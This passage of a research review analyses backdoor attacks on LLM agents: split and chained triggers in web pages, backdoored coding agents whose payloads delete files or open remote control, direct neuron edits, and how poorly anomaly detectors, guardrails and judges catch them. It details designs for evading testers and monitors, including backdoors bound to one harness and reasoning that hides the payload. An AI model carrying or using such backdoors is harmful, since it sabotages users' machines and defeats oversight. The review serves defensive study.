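Later work on chat models put the parts of the trigger in separate messages. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B to refuse a harmless request once two rare words had appeared in two different user messages. The training data also included conversations with only one of the words, paired with a normal answer. With 5% of the conversations poisoned, the ASR was above 99%, and it made little difference which messages contained the words. The paper compares splitting the trigger to secret sharing in cryptography, where a set number of pieces reveals a message and one piece fewer reveals nothing.

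The parts of a trigger can be topics instead of words. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, trained models to give a harmful answer to a question on one topic if the user had raised another topic earlier in the conversation. With Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 94% when both topics were harmful, and 93% when the user had first asked an innocent question about banking. A clean model gave harmful answers in 12% and 3% of the same tests, respectively. When only one harmful topic came up, the backdoored model gave a safe answer 96% of the time, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the backdoor. Further training on 20,000 clean conversations lowered the ASR to 72% and 71%.

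These results make it plausible that a trigger could be split across an agent's observations. Many agents are trained on data that stores web pages in the user role, so two pages look much like two user messages. But the chat experiments used short conversations, whereas an agent may read thousands of words between one part of the trigger and the next. None of these studies trained a model on a trigger whose parts all arrive in tool outputs. One of the backdoors that Syros and colleagues planted in coding agents also requires a particular tool, but this is a condition on the deployment rather than a second signal in an observation.

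### A chain through an online store

*Chain-of-Trigger*, published in October 2025 by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, comes closer to a trigger spread over several pages. The attacker in this study trains an agent for online shopping and offers it to the public. The payload is to buy the most expensive item in the WebShop store, and the agent gets there in three steps:

1. A rare string in the user's request makes the agent take a first diverted action.
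2. The page that this action returns contains a second trigger, and the agent takes the next diverted action.
3. The following page contains a third trigger, and the agent takes the last one.

Someone has to get the first trigger into the user's request, so no web page can start the chain by itself. The design therefore combines a query attack with an observation attack, and it is not evidence that a website owner could hijack an agent this way.

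The researchers did not have to plant the other two triggers either. They explored the store in advance, worked out a route to the target product and picked distinctive words from the pages along it. An attacker who copied this method would not need to edit the store's pages. But the attacker would depend on those pages staying the same, since a seller who renamed the product could unknowingly break the chain.

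If $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th trigger, $o_t$ the current observation (the request, for $k=1$) and $S_t$ the set of triggers that the agent has already seen and acted on, the agent takes the $k$-th diverted action when

$$\tau_k \in o_t \quad\text{and}\quad S_t = \{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_{k-1}\}.$$

When some triggers have appeared but this condition fails, the agent abandons the diversion and returns to the user's task, which the paper calls a rollback action. The training data contains four kinds of examples to teach this rule. Each example pairs the history up to some step with the action that should follow.

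| Kind of example | What the history contains | Action that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary shopping | The expert's next action |
| Valid chain | Every trigger so far, in order | The next diverted action |
| Interrupted chain | The earlier triggers, but not the expected one | Rollback |
| Out of sequence | A later trigger without an earlier one | Rollback |

The out-of-sequence examples remove the shortcut that the word in the input text gave LLaMA-7B. A page with the third trigger normally appears only after the first two have taken effect, so without these examples the agent could learn to look for the third trigger alone. Based on the proportions in the paper, about 71% of the examples for the text models were clean, 20% showed a valid chain and 9% showed a rollback. A poison rate of 20% is realistic here because the attacker controls all of training.

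The researchers attacked four text models. AgentLM-7B and AgentEvol-7B had already been trained on the store, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B had not.

| Model | ASR at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Highest false-trigger rate | Lowest rollback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 100%, 100%, 100% | 4% | 95% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99%, 98%, 95% | 0% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100%, 95%, 100% | 0% | 100% |

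*The last two columns give the worst result for any incomplete set of triggers.*

The paper gives the ASR for each step separately. If failures at different steps are independent, Llama 3.1 8B would complete the whole chain in about 92% of runs ($0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.95$) and Qwen3-8B in 95%. Tests at the third step covered all six incomplete combinations of triggers. The highest false-trigger rate was 4%, when AgentLM-7B saw only the third trigger, so the model still occasionally took the shortcut. Llama 3.1 8B never continued an incomplete chain, but with one combination it failed to roll back in 43% of tests.

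These low false-trigger rates do not apply to the first action. The string in the request causes that action by itself in 99% to 100% of tests, whatever the later pages contain. An auditor who found the string and tried it would see the agent deviate from its task immediately, even if the purchase never followed.

The group repeated the attack on AgentLM-7B with other triggers and payloads. One version used a different rare string to start a chain towards products in a certain price range, and another used a common English word to start a chain towards a particular brand. The ASR was 100% in both. According to the paper, the rare string gave slightly sharper boundaries, but its table shows the opposite. When the third trigger was missing, the chain still continued in 20% of tests with the rare string and in none with the common word. The payloads also differed, so the choice of word may not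 explain the result. A common word would also start the chain for customers who happen to use it.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that sees the store as images, are less certain. A summary table gives an ASR of 100% at the third step, but a more detailed table gives 75%. The summary figures are identical to those of AgentLM-7B in the text experiments, which suggests a copying error, so 75% is probably more reliable.

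### Whether the backdoor makes agents more robust

*Chain-of-Trigger* also claims that the backdoor makes agents better at their normal work and less easily confused by faulty pages. The researchers compared each original model with one fine-tuned on clean data and one fine-tuned on the poisoned mixture. They tested all three in the normal store, in one that returned nothing at the first step, and in one that sometimes returned an unrelated page.

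| Model | Normal store | First page missing | Unrelated pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 38 / 56 / 68 | 0 / 59 / 61 | 26 / 39 / 47 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 80 / 78 / 80 | 0 / 55 / 78 | 58 / 55 / 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 / 6 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 / 18 / 10 | 1 / 22 / 10 | 1 / 8 / 7 |

*Task success in percent for the original model, the version trained on clean data and the backdoored version.*

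The researchers attribute the gains to the rollback examples, which show the agent unexpected pages and teach it to recover. This is plausible, because expert trajectories contain few mishaps to learn from. If so, the benefit comes from the recovery examples rather than the backdoor. A developer could write similar examples without a trigger or payload, but the study includes no model trained that way for comparison.

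The claim also holds only for the two models that had already been exposed to the store in training. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B did better after clean training in every test where the scores differed.

The tests with unrelated pages provide little evidence about robustness. The paper's appendix separates the runs that received such a page from those that didn't, and its percentages imply that about 57 of 200 runs did. The backdoored AgentLM-7B completed one of these runs and the backdoored AgentEvol-7B completed five, while the other versions completed none. The backdoored AgentLM-7B's lead over the clean version therefore came almost entirely from runs without an unrelated page. The best evidence for the robustness claim is AgentEvol-7B's rise from 55% to 78% when the first page was missing. When the third round's feedback was missing, the backdoored AgentLM-7B scored 3% and the clean version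 7%.

Still, someone who compared the three versions of AgentLM-7B by task success would choose the one with the backdoor.

### How long a signal keeps its influence

Both designs work only if an early observation affects what the agent does several steps later. *BackdoorAgent* seems to measure this. It tests seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or drive a vehicle. At every step, the agent adds its plans, retrieved memories and tool outputs to its context, so a trigger in any of them can affect later steps.

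These attacks do not appear to change the model's weights. The paper describes all of them as alterations to one component while the agent runs, and many of the models are commercial ones, such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, whose weights the researchers could not have edited. The attack by Wang and colleagues may be an exception, because the researchers tested it only on open models. It succeeded in just 7% to 27% of those tests, far below the rates for the web tasks in the original study, as one would expect if nobody had trained the models to respond to the trigger. The results are therefore closer to prompt injection and poisoned memory than to a trained backdoor.

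*BackdoorAgent* doesn't measure persistence separately from attack success. According to its abstract, triggers in agents built on GPT models persisted in about 44% of attacks on plans, 78% of attacks on memory and 60% of attacks on tool outputs. The results give the same three numbers as average attack success rates, so they measure how often the attacks worked, not how many steps a trigger stayed effective. Measuring that would require placing a trigger at a known step and varying how much the agent reads before it can carry out the payload.

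With the five open models, one attack on the agent's plans succeeded in 92% to 98% of driving tests, but in only 12% to 22% of tests where the agent answered questions or wrote code. The researchers explain that each altered driving decision changes the situation the agent faces next, so small errors accumulate. Errors could build up in the same way with a chain of triggers, because each diverted action determines which page the agent reads next.

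A trigger can also persist in the agent's own output. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, a signal in the model's earlier replies activates the backdoor, and those replies remain in the conversation history in later turns. An agent that copied part of a trigger from a page into its notes could keep that part in context even after the harness had removed the page.

### Accidental firing and delivery

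Adding parts to a trigger makes accidental firing rarer but the trigger harder to deliver. If each of $m$ independent parts appears by chance in a share $q$ of runs, all of them appear together in a share $q^m$. If each part that the attacker places reaches the agent with probability $s$, all of them do with probability $s^m$. With invented values of $q = 1\%$ and $s = 0.8$, both parts of a two-part trigger would appear by chance in 0.01% of runs, and an attacker would deliver both with probability 64%.

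| Parts | Accidental coincidences per million runs | Deliveries in which every part arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% |
| 3 | 1 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 41% |

A trigger split into three parts activates by accident once in a million runs, but nearly half of the attacker's attempts fail because at least one part is missing. The harness can lose a part when it converts a page to text, or when it shortens the history to save space before the last part arrives.

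The agent must also visit every page that holds a part. In the earlier example of a million runs, 1,000 loaded the attacker's page and the agent carried out the payload in 624. Suppose the attacker spreads three parts over three pages, and half of the agents that open one page go on to the next. Only 250 runs then reach all three pages. All the parts survive in 128 of those runs, and the attacker hijacks about 100 of them at the same ASR of 78%. Putting all the parts on one page avoids this loss of visitors, but anyone who examines that page has the whole trigger.

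The figure of one accident per million is optimistic because words on the same subject tend to appear together, so the parts are seldom independent. Zhang and Pei's second trigger word cut false activations to about a quarter, whereas an independent word would have cut them to about a hundredth.

The larger problem is that no trained model applies the rule perfectly. In the example with three parts, about 29,400 of every million runs contain exactly one part by chance. If the model fires on a single part just 1% of the time, that adds 294 unintended firings to the one expected from all three parts appearing by chance. Even if the model never fired on a single part in 393 tests, the size of the test set in *Chain-of-Trigger*, its true rate could be as high as 0.8%, which would mean more than 200 unintended firings per million runs. To gain the full benefit of a third part, the attacker would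 need a single-part firing rate of about 0.003% or less, and around 100,000 tests to confirm it.

A chain has a different trade-off because its triggers are not independent. Once the first trigger fires, the agent's own actions lead it to the others. In a fixed store, it can therefore reach them almost every time, but the rate of accidental diversions depends on how rare the first trigger is, no matter how many follow. On a live marketplace, sellers change titles and products sell out, so the chain could break at any later step. *Chain-of-Trigger* did not test how often that would happen.

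## Trials in working coding agents

Kerkoporta, a November 2026 study by Syros and colleagues at Northeastern University and Microsoft, ran backdoored models in three harnesses that programmers use for daily work: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and the open-source Pi. This is closer to ordinary use than the earlier experiments, which ran in simulated stores, research benchmarks or tests of a single command. The agent received a harmless request about a code repository, and the trigger was in a file's name or contents.

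Each tool in these harnesses has a fixed call format, and the payload in Kerkoporta is a call in that format. In the 2024 experiments, the model wrote its actions as text in a format specific to one piece of software, which tied the backdoor to that software. Modern harnesses describe their tools in similar ways, so a backdoor learned in one might work in another.

### Poisoned programming tasks

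Syros and colleagues attacked Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B because these models are small enough for people to run on their own computers. The clean training data consisted of trajectories from a much larger Qwen model that solved about 2,400 programming tasks in Claude Code. To make the poisoned examples, the researchers added the trigger to a tool output and changed the agent's next action.

The researchers trained separate models for three payloads. The first deletes the files the agent is working on, which also ends the task. The second installs a hook that reports every later command on the machine to the attacker, and the third opens a connection through which the attacker can control the machine. With the second and third payloads, the agent still finishes the user's job. In the paper's example, its final reply mentions only the work the user asked for.

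The poison rates in this study, 25% and 50%, need converting before anyone compares them with other work. They are relative to the clean set, and each poisoned example comes with one counterfactual example. For a stated rate $\rho$, the poisoned share of all training examples is

$$\frac{\rho}{1 + 2\rho},$$

or about 17% for the lower rate and 25% for the higher. (One sentence in the paper could mean that the poisoned tasks replace clean ones, in which case the shares would be 20% and 33%.) Either way they are far above the few percent that sufficed in some of the earlier experiments. If the 2,400 trajectories are the whole clean set, the two rates correspond to about 600 and 1,200 poisoned examples.

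### Familiar tasks and new repositories

The group tested each model in two settings. The first used tasks held out from the training collection. The second used five public repositories that were not part of training, each with its own request. These requests included listing and explaining the files, summarising the project, and finding certain comments in the code and following the instructions in them. A run counted as a success only if the agent made the malicious call and the call had its intended effect, which is stricter than checking the model's text.

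| Model and payload | Familiar tasks, 25% / 50% | New repositories, 25% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, deletes files | 95% / 95% | 63% / 84% |
| 4B, reports commands | 92% / 86% | 33% / 95% |
| 4B, opens connection | 86% / 94% | 44% / 90% |
| 9B, deletes files | 100% / 100% | 49% / 94% |
| 9B, reports commands | 95% / 94% | 58% / 84% |
| 9B, opens connection | 97% / 95% | 58% / 89% |

*ASR in Claude Code at the two stated poison rates.*

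At the lower poison rate, the ASR was 86% to 100% on familiar tasks but 33% to 63% elsewhere, so testing only on familiar tasks would have overstated it. Most of the earlier studies tested in the same environment that supplied their training data, so their figures may also be too high. Doubling the poison rate closed most of the gap, but it also doubled the number of poisoned examples, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

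The small differences in the familiar column mean little. All its values are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test tasks, so the drop from 92% to 86% in the second row would be a difference of four tasks.

Results varied much more between individual new repositories than the averages show. At the lower rate, the 4B model that deletes files deleted them in every run in one repository and in no runs in another. Its average of 63% has a standard error of about 18 points across the five repositories, so a different five could have given a very different average. In the repository with no successes, the other two payloads also failed in every run, although the agent read the trigger each time. At the higher rate, success rates in that repository were 65% to 100%.

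The trigger's location does not explain this. At the higher rate, triggers worked in an average of 94% of runs when placed in file contents and 82% when placed in file names. But at the lower rate, the best and worst repositories both had the trigger in file contents. The request also varied with the location, so the wording of the task may matter as much.

The ASR also excludes runs in which the agent never opened the file containing the trigger. In one repository, the 4B model that reports commands read the trigger in only 11 of 20 runs. Across all five repositories, it carried out the payload in 85 of 100 runs, compared with the 95% ASR in the table.

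### What counterfactual examples teach

Each counterfactual example matches its poisoned partner up to the tool output that held the trigger. The toy model shows why such a pair works better than an unrelated clean example. Let $p^{+}$ be the probability of the payload in the poisoned example and $p^{0}$ the probability in its partner. Both have the feature $z = 1$, such as being a file listing, and only the poisoned one has the trigger. Added over the pair, the derivatives are

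$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (p^{+} - 1) + p^{0}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = p^{+} - 1.$$

At first, training raises both the weight of the listing, $v$, and the weight of the trigger, $w$. Once the two probabilities add up to more than 1, the derivative with respect to $v$ becomes positive and training lowers $v$ again. The derivative with respect to $w$ stays negative until the payload is certain, so $w$ keeps rising. Training pushes the weight of anything the two examples share both up and down, but it only pushes the trigger's weight up.

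The low false-trigger rates reported earlier fit this account but don't prove it. Each rate comes from 100 clean runs, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Syros and colleagues report no results for a model trained without counterfactual examples, so nobody knows how often such a model would have misfired. The web agents of Boisvert and colleagues don't provide that comparison either, because the clean originals of the poisoned pages apparently stayed in the data and would have served as counterfactual examples.

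### Reasoning that names the trigger

The Qwen3.5 models write out their reasoning before each action. In the poisoned examples, this reasoning includes statements that the trigger is present and that the payload should follow, and a later step includes a note that the payload has run. Syros and colleagues removed this text from the examples for one payload, the hook that reports commands, and kept the higher poison rate.

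| Model | Familiar tasks, with / without | New repositories, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 86% / 2% | 95% / 1% |
| 9B | 94% / 61% | 84% / 0% |

*ASR with and without reasoning about the trigger in the poisoned examples.*

The 9B model still learned something without it, but what it learned worked only on familiar tasks. The model may have picked up features of the training tasks that happened to accompany the payload.

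Why the sentence matters so much is not settled. One explanation is that it divides a difficult step into two easy ones. Let $r$ be the event that the model's reasoning mentions the trigger. When the trigger is present, the chance of the payload is

$$\Pr[r]\,\Pr[\text{payload} \mid r] + \Pr[\bar r]\,\Pr[\text{payload} \mid \bar r],$$

where $\bar r$ means that the reasoning doesn't mention it. Remarking on an odd string in a file is easy for a language model, and after a sentence that announces the payload, the matching tool call is the natural continuation. Without such a sentence, the model has just written several lines about the user's task and must then make a call that has nothing to do with them. Its previous training taught it to act on its reasoning, so the second term stays small.

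The paper is inconsistent about what was removed from the examples in this comparison. The text describes removing only the passages about the trigger and the payload, but the results caption describes removing the reasoning trace. If the examples had no reasoning at all, the models learned the payload in a format they don't use when they run, and that mismatch could have caused part of the collapse.

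This result helps defenders, because a user or monitoring program that reads the model's reasoning would see what the model is about to do. Syros and colleagues cite related research in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's outputs while its reasoning looked harmless. They expect that a similar approach could hide this backdoor too, but they did not test it.

### Normal skill after reinforcement learning

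Fine-tuning on the mixture made both models worse at ordinary programming. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 clean tasks to recover the lost skill, which they measured on two benchmarks, TerminalBench-Lite (short command-line jobs) and SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports from public Python projects).

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR in new repositories |
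|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 / 42.8 | 42.9 / 51.8 | – |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1 / 37.9 | 38.1 / 49.7 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 / 58.4 | 40.9 / 51.1 | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9 / 51.3 | 54.3 / 59.2 | – |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8 / 50.5 | 47.4 / 56.9 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 / 57.8 | 47.3 / 57.9 | 83.8% |

*Benchmark scores out of 100. The first value includes all runs and the second leaves out runs that hit the time limit.*

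The ASR hardly moved, just as with the customer-service agents of Boisvert and colleagues, because the clean tasks never contain the trigger.

Reinforcement learning restored less of the lost skill than Syros and colleagues suggest when they write that it recovers most or all of the loss. If timed-out runs are excluded, their claim is true of the smaller model on both benchmarks, and on the first that model overtakes the original. The larger model regained less than one of the five points it had lost on TerminalBench-Lite and none of the seven it had lost on SWE-bench Verified. It looks recovered only when timed-out runs are excluded, and a user waiting for an answer would notice those. After fine-tuning, it timed out 92 times on SWE-bench Verified, up from 46, probably because it had learned its teacher's longer reasoning.

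The comparison with the original model also favours the backdoored one, because the reinforcement learning used the same simple harness as the benchmarks and only the backdoored model had been trained in it. An original model given the same reinforcement learning, without the backdoor, would be a fairer baseline. The initial drop in score may have little to do with the backdoor, since the paper cites other work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered scores by about five points.

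### Transfer between harnesses

Syros and colleagues tested how much the user's choice of harness matters by taking models trained on Claude Code trajectories and running them unchanged in the other two harnesses.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 9B | 91% | 77% | 63% |

*Average ASR in the five new repositories at the 50% rate. These appear to be separate runs from those in the first table.*

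Pi's shell tool is much like Claude Code's. Codex requires the model to wrap commands differently, so the agent has to express the payload in a form it never saw during the attack. When the agent made the malicious call, it reproduced the payload almost perfectly in every harness, so changing the harness mostly affects whether the backdoor fires.

The averages again combine very different results from individual repositories. In Codex, the 4B model carried out the payload in 90% of runs in one repository and in none in another. The 9B model's rate ranged from zero to 100%. In Pi, the 4B model carried out the payload in at least 85% of runs in four repositories and never in the fifth. A developer who tested a suspect model in only one harness and one repository could easily conclude that it was safe.

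### A backdoor for one harness only

An attacker may prefer a backdoor that works in only one harness, for example to reach the users of one product and stay inactive on a tester's machine. Syros and colleagues trained models with a backdoor that fires only when the trigger is present and the harness offers a particular tool specific to Claude Code. The tool's name only has to appear in the list of available tools, and the agent doesn't have to use it.

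This condition has two parts, so the models needed partial examples in training, as with a split trigger. Some examples had the trigger without the tool, others had the tool without the trigger, and in both the agent behaved normally. The researchers also had to keep the models from relying on other differences between the tool lists, such as the order of the tools.

| Condition, trigger present | 4B | 9B |
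|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with the tool | 63% | 95% |
| Claude Code without the tool | 0% | 0% |
| Pi | 0% | 0% |

*ASR for the backdoor bound to one harness.*

The extra condition lowered the success rate of the smaller 4B model, which had reached 97% in Claude Code without one. The larger model's success rate did not fall, but the model became slightly less precise. With no trigger present, it carried out the payload in 5% of runs with the tool, 1% without the tool and 2% in Pi. The 4B model had no false triggers in any of these three settings.

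The backdoor would not activate in Pi even if a tester knew the trigger and put it in a file. To set it off, the tester needs the same harness and tools as the victim. The group's own test configuration cut Claude Code's roughly 40 tools to a small subset to keep the agents light, and a tester who did the same might remove the tool the backdoor depends on.

### How far the trials resemble real use

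The trials used real harnesses and repositories, but other parts of the setup favoured the attacker. Syros and colleagues controlled all of the training, whereas an attacker who only supplies data could not, for example, add a round of reinforcement learning. They conclude that coding agents take more effort to backdoor than chat models.

The trigger was a single artificial string, identical in training and testing, which the researchers placed in the repository just before each run. The trials therefore don't show whether a common phrase or a more abstract signal in a file would work as well. The researchers also didn't test models larger than nine billion parameters. Of the two model sizes they tested, neither was consistently easier to attack.

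All the compromised agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments where the payloads could do no outside damage. The study also didn't test agents with a person stepping in between their actions, so the attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the attack takes effect in an agent working alone. A programmer who has to approve each command might stop the payload or might approve it along with the rest.

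### Lazarus: editing neurons directly

In the same month, Microsoft researchers presented a backdoor that does not require fine-tuning the model on poisoned data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Yuchen Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Lazarus that rewrites fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. The attacker must be able to change the file that holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A compromised account or storage system could give such access, even to a model that a company developed itself, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

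TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration that used a common error message as an observation trigger. The researchers changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, and asked the agent to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. Like a common word, this message can appear without an attacker planting it, but a backdoor that fired whenever a server was down would soon attract attention.

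The method uses the last of the model's feed-forward layers, which add a correction to the model's internal state before it predicts the next token. The correction is a sum over thousands of neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_{n} a_n(h)\, w_n.$$

Here $h$ is the state entering the layer, $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to it, and $w_n$ is the direction in which that neuron pushes the prediction. Some neurons contribute so little on ordinary text that switching them off barely changes the output. Lazarus assigns each of these dormant neurons one token of the payload. The neuron stays almost inactive until the context contains the trigger and the preceding payload tokens, and then makes its token the most likely prediction. In the toy model, this amounts to setting $b$ and $w$ by hand, although an optional refinement step adjusts the edited neurons with a short round of training.

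A payload of $P$ tokens needs about $P$ neurons. This limits the command's length but not the damage it can do, because a short command can fetch a long program.

Zeng and colleagues also prove a bound on the side effects. Suppose that switching off the chosen neurons changes the model's predictions by an average of $\kappa$, measured as KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ). If the triggered states are cleanly separable from ordinary ones, an edit exists that produces the payload and shifts the next-token probabilities by at most

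$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon$$

on average, where the attacker can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the first term is about 2.2 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the ordinary text that the attacker used to choose and fit the neurons, so it promises nothing about other inputs.

In the main tests, the payload was a harmless command that prints a marker. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, with seven edited neurons fitted on 23 recorded trajectories, predicted the whole command in 98.8% of 1,009 contexts with the trigger and in none of 2,169 without it. The larger Qwen3.6-27B, with six edited neurons, reached 51% when they were fitted on 23 trajectories and 84% when they were fitted on about 2,400. The edited Qwen model solved 37 of 88 command-line tasks and the original solved 41, a difference that could be due to chance.

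These rates are not directly comparable with Kerkoporta's because Lazarus measured whether the model would predict the payload at a given point in a recorded trajectory, while Kerkoporta let the agent run and checked the effect on the machine. Lazarus also counted a trigger in the agent's own text as an observation trigger, whereas Kerkoporta placed triggers only in tool outputs.

For its clean contexts, Kerkoporta used the same request in the same repository with the trigger removed. For observation triggers, Zeng and colleagues instead used other trajectories in which the trigger had never appeared. They found that a simple classifier given only the preceding text could predict better than chance whether the trigger was about to appear. Some of the edited neurons' precision could therefore come from recognising the kind of task, and a test on matched contexts would show how much.

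Lazarus also works less reliably with some harness formats than with others. In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted one edit of the Qwen model on 15 ways of writing the same action. The edited model produced the complete malicious action in 75% and 26% of tests with two agents whose formats were used in the fitting, and in 40% with a third whose format was new. Fitting on a format evidently doesn't guarantee success with it, though the edit had fewer than 40 triggered examples for each format.

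A few rewritten neurons can be easier to detect than a change spread over billions of weights. A detector that examined the last layer, without the original model for comparison, flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5, asked to inspect full models, recognised 56% of the edited ones and called 41% of them clean. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited models and called none of them clean, but it also declined to give a verdict on nearly all the unedited models.

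All the edited models in these tests came from the same method and the same three originals. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. Help Net Security quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that comparing a model with its original weights is more dependable. The comparison would reveal a handful of neurons that had changed a great deal. But it would probably not single out a model like Kerkoporta's, because poisoned fine-tuning makes small changes in many places, just as legitimate fine-tuning does.

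## Tests of filters and retraining against triggers in observations

A developer can compare a suspect model's weights with the original only if a trustworthy original exists. Otherwise, the developer has to look for the backdoor in the training data or in what the agent reads and does, or try to remove it by retraining the model.

Triggers are harder to filter out of observations than out of the user's request. A developer can check the request once, before the agent starts. A trigger in an observation can appear at any later step, in a tool output that the user never sees, and it need not contain an instruction that a filter could recognise. The defender therefore has to check every observation, and the errors accumulate. If errors are independent, a filter that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary pages would interrupt 19% of clean runs in which the agent reads four pages and 64% of those in which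 it reads twenty.

One existing defence rewords the user's request before the agent acts on it, in the hope of removing the trigger. This doesn't apply to triggers in observations, because rewording a request for sneakers, for example, cannot remove a brand name from the results page. When Li and colleagues tried the defence against triggers in the request, the attack still succeeded in 46% to 99% of tests.

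### An anomaly detector on the agent's thoughts

Yang and colleagues looked for signs of the backdoor in the thoughts that their shopping agents wrote before each action. They used DAN, a detector that some of them had earlier helped to develop for text classifiers. It measures how far the model's internal state is from the states that clean examples produce. If $h$ is the state during a thought, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean states, the anomaly score rests on the Mahalanobis distance

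$$s(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

A deviation counts for more in a direction in which clean states rarely vary.

The researchers took $h$ either from the last token of a thought or from the average over all its tokens. In one setting, the detector had to examine every thought. In the other, the researchers specified which thought followed the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know.

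| Setting | Query trigger: AUROC | Query trigger: accepted as clean | Observation trigger: AUROC | Observation trigger: accepted as clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step unknown | 74% / 74% | 95% / 96% | 62% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
| Step known | 81% / 82% | 83% / 91% | 68% / 69% | 100% / 100% |

*The first value in each cell is for the last token and the second for the average.*

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

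A detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The researchers set theirs so that 5% of clean validation cases would cause false alarms. At that threshold, random guessing would catch 5% of the poisoned cases. The detector did no better against the query trigger when the step was unknown. With the observation trigger, it caught none of the poisoned cases in either setting.

A detector with an AUROC of 65% can miss every poisoned thought when its threshold is set to flag only 5% of clean thoughts. For example, if every poisoned thought scores higher than exactly 65% of clean thoughts, none reaches the threshold, which lies above 95% of clean thoughts. To catch the poisoned thoughts, the defender would have to accept false alarms on about 35% of clean ones.

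Revealing the step when the trigger appears raised the AUROC for observation triggers by only four to six points, so uncertainty about timing explains little of the failure. Yang and colleagues suggest that the payload is hard to detect because it is a short phrase in a long thought. An agent that has just read a results page will also mention brands for legitimate reasons. Part of the gap between the attacks may also come from their different payloads.

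### Guardrails on training data

Boisvert and colleagues tested two guardrail models, which screen text for attacks and harmful content, by running them on the training examples before fine-tuning. They set Llama Firewall to look for prompt injections, insecure code and hidden characters, and Granite Guardian to look for harm, unethical behaviour and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules).

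| Training data | Llama Firewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Web, from a data supplier | 7.02% / 7.74% | 0.50% / 0.65% |
| Customer service, from a data supplier | 0% / 1.7% | 0% / 0% |
| Web, from a poisoned environment | 0% / 6.46% | 0.59% / 0.15% |
| Customer service, from a poisoned environment | 0% / 6.0% | 0% / 0% |

*The first value in each cell is the share of poisoned examples flagged and the second is the share of clean examples flagged.*

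On the supplier's web data, Llama Firewall flagged clean examples slightly more often than poisoned ones. If a developer started with a poison rate of 5% and deleted everything the filter flagged, the rate would rise to 5.04%. The paper's text lists the two flag rates as 16.6% and 16.9%, which contradicts its table but leads to the same conclusion.

Llama Firewall flagged none of the examples from the poisoned environments. This result is more surprising, because the attacker had placed full instructions to the agent in the pages and tool outputs, and the filter should find that kind of text. The lack of an instruction therefore can't be the only reason these filters fail. A better injection filter might block this route into the training data, but a supplier's examples would contain no instruction for it to detect, only a privacy notice or a passage about accessibility.

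### Guardrails and judges on running agents

The same two guardrails also monitored the finished agents. They checked each observation and the action that followed, and ended the run if they flagged either.

| Agent and source of the backdoor | No guardrail | Llama Firewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, supplied data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web, supplied data | 100% | 80.9% | 95.2% |
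| Customer service, poisoned environment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web, poisoned environment | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

*ASR with and without a guardrail. The supplied data had a poison rate of 50%.*

Llama Firewall stopped 0.3% to 3.2% of clean shop runs but none of the leaks in these customer-service tests. It had its largest effect in the table on the web agent, where it prevented about a fifth of the leaks. Some of that may have been luck, because it couldn't tell poisoned examples from clean ones on the training pages, and a filter that stops runs at random also stops some attacks. The web agent's task success fell from 14.4% to 11.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

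The researchers also asked three versions of GPT-5 to judge whether an agent's behaviour was malicious.

| Judge | Web: attacks caught / false alarms | Customer service: attacks caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% / 0% | 88% / 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% / 0% | 0% / 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% / 0% | 23% / 34% |

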